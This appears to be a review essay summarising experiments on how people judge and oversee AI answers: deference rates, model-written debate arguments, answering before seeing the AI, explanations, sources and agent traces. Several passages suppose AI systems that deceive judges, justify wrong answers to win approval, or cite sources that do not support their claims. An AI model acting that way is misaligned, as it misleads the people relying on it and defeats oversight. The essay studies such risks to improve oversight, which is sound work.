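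In Study 1, each of 192 participants answered four questions. The researchers had collected the model's own answers beforehand, and three of the four were right. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. Everyone first gave a probability for each option. Half then saw model-written arguments for both options. Finally, everyone questioned the model and could revise their probabilities.

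Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the model's original answer. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had originally got wrong, but missed about 100 of the 576 it had got right.

In 20 of those 72 successes, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from its responses, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

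The group that saw both arguments was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference that was not significant. But when the model was wrong, the arguments made participants significantly more accurate, and the researchers saw no comparable drop in accuracy when it was right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

The arguments may have made people more sceptical in general without making them better at spotting the model's errors. Someone who initially gave the model's answer a 50% chance of being right would have moved to about 74% after seeing both arguments, compared with 83% without them. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would also widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but found no significant evidence of this.

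Showing people two candidate answers had a similarly limited effect in a larger collection of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed participants its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but always choosing the model's first answer would have given 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong, even though the second answer gave them an alternative.

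### Research that confirms the answer

Recchia and colleagues gave participants much more time in Study 2. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each, on the same four subjects. For every question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, searched the internet for about 20 minutes, and gave a final one. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

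The list of suggested points did not help. Participants who had it scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and neither group did better than it would have by deferring. Experts thought that only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took every detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion. For instance, a legal answer can state three rules correctly but apply the wrong one, and a search will confirm all three rules.

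Misleading search results could have had the same effect on someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer. A proper test would have given a large group the same research time without the AI. Only ten people worked that way, and they weren't randomly assigned. They averaged 73%, the same as the others, but two of them, at 90% and 88%, outscored all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

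Answering first did not stop judges from drifting towards wrong answers. All 106 judges had given a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, but these first estimates were on average barely better than chance, so the judges had little basis for resisting a wrong answer.

### Committing first

Giving a first answer may affect experts more, because they are more likely to have a view of their own to commit to. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. One group saw an AI's findings alongside the image. The other recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the AI's findings and could revise.

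Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings agreed with them less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. On the findings that experts usually agree about, these radiologists were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the group that saw the AI's findings from the start. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. Both gaps are small given how few radiologists took part. After seeing the AI's findings, those who had answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs.

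Overall accuracy was 90% for radiologists who answered first and 91% for the others. They would have scored 94% by always deferring. These figures overstate everyone's skill because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

Other results are also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier studies with lay participants. Answering first slightly improved predictions in one, made no difference in another and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments in which people who judged before receiving wrong AI support were more accurate than those who judged after it. When the support was right, seeing it before judging helped in the first experiment but not significantly in the larger second one. The experiments show that wrong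 advice can mislead people, but not that answering first would have protected them once they saw the advice. *AI Watchdog (2026)* describes a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of making people think before accepting the AI's advice all failed to reduce its influence.

Clinicians who wrote out their diagnoses did about equally well whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 doctors on written cases. The doctors scored 75% before any AI help, 85% when a customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion first, and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI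 alone scored between 87% and 90%, so doctors would have done at least as well by deferring to it.

The doctors also influenced the AI. When the doctor answered first, GPT-4 read that answer before giving its own opinion, and its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. An AI that reads the judge's answer first no longer gives an independent opinion, even if it is instructed to.

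In another trial with open-ended cases, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the AI rarely led doctors to abandon a correct answer. They lost more accuracy by not taking its good advice. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with AI help and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

### When an independent answer is worth having

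People who have already answered tend to keep their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and resisted it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In their calculations, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

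In their averages, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People who saw its advice ended up right in about 18 of the 34. The tie-breaker was right in about 21, the same number as deferring to the AI every time. Its advantage over deference is therefore the kind of error that remains, since it stopped about 6 of the AI's 13 mistakes but also rejected about 6 of its right answers.

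This fits a general rule for two-option questions. As before, g and c are the probabilities that the judge's own answer and the AI's are right, and their errors are independent. The probability that they disagree and the judge is right is g(1 − c), and the probability that they disagree and the AI is right is c(1 − g). The first is larger only if g is larger than c. So a judge who is weaker than the AI and knows nothing else about the question should side with the AI whenever they disagree.

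The judge's answer can still show where to look for errors. The table assumes an AI that is right 75% of the time.

| Judge's own accuracy | AI is wrong when they agree | AI is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 21% | 29% |
| 65% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 8% | 57% |

If judges are 55% accurate on their own, as Recchia's participants were before they consulted the model, their disagreement with the AI is little sign that it is wrong. If they are 65% accurate, disagreement more than doubles the chance that the AI is wrong, so it makes sense to send those cases to an expert.

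Agreement between the judge and the AI means something different when the judge writes an answer instead of picking one. Suppose the judge can produce the right answer 10% of the time, the AI is still right 75% of the time, and two wrong answers match only 2% of the time. The judge and the AI will then agree on 8% of questions, and the AI will be right on 94% of those. When they disagree, the AI will be wrong 27% of the time, hardly more than the 25% expected without asking the judge. A weak judge's written answers can therefore confirm a few of the AI's answers but are almost no help in assessing the rest.

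Real judges know some subjects better than others, so a judge who is weaker on average may still be right to keep their own answer on a particular question, provided their confidence is justified. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had given a different answer from an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who switches half the time at a confidence of 2 would switch about a quarter of the time at 4. Confident mistakes are therefore the hardest to correct, and asking people to answer first gives them the chance to make such mistakes.

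### Explanations and sources

The material shown with an AI's answer can matter as much as when the judge sees the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are derived from the reported averages.

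| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and all beat the 70% they would have scored by always deferring. But people who read the explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as either other group. By these figures, the explanations mainly lowered the threshold for accepting an answer, as they did for Cai's model judges. The effect came mostly from lists and summaries. On short facts such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

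Part of the effect comes from how Irons and colleagues produced the explanations. They told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it seemed correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer despite its instructions. An honest checker would presumably do less harm, but training a model to win a judge's approval rewards one-sided explanations.

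According to *AI Watchdog*, five earlier studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the task. This would explain why a paragraph from the source helps. The reader can compare it directly with the answer, whereas checking an explanation of a legal conclusion may take as much knowledge as answering the question.

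Links to sources may reassure people without leading them to check anything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* describes an experiment in which listing sources with answers reduced overreliance, although participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had vetted those sources, but a careless or deceptive AI could list equally respectable ones that don't support its answer.

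Showing the AI's steps has a similar drawback. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who accepted a wrong answer from a web-browsing agent often did so because its process looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

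### Wrong options that people remember

Students who pick a distractor on a multiple-choice test sometimes repeat it later as fact. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects (2008)*, people read passages, took a multiple-choice test, and later answered questions on the same material without options. Those who were told the correct answers, either right after the first test or after a delay, later gave more right answers and repeated fewer distractors than those who were not.

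Judges of AI could be more likely than students to absorb wrong answers, because a debater argues for the wrong answer as persuasively as possible. Someone who reads hundreds of debates about medicine might come to believe some of the losing claims and apply them to later cases. The 2008 experiment tested memory for passages, so it is not known whether, or how often, this happens to judges. The effect would matter most when the same person judges many related questions. A model judge carries nothing over if it sees each question afresh and receives no further training.

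Real oversight can seldom offer such feedback because reference answers are usually unavailable. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every question, and acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties of real oversight. The feedback seems to have taught participants little about using the model, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task. But it may have kept them from leaving the experiment with false beliefs. A developer could mix in questions with known answers and correct the judge on those, but this would protect the judge only against the distractors in those questions.

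### Picking or writing, with the same questions

None of these experiments gave judges of AI output the same questions and randomly assigned them to pick an answer or write one. The Leiden and NBME studies compared the two formats on matched questions, but their examinees were not judging AI output. Xu and colleagues used both multiple-choice and free-text questions, but asked each question in only one format, so comparing the formats would also mean comparing different questions.

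A suitable trial would give every judge the same question and the same AI argument. One group would pick an answer from a list and another would write one. Half of each group would also answer before seeing the argument, to show what they already knew. Answering first could change their later answers, just as seeing the options changed what the Leiden students wrote afterwards. The other half would therefore skip the first answer, so that the trial could measure how much asking for it changes the verdict.
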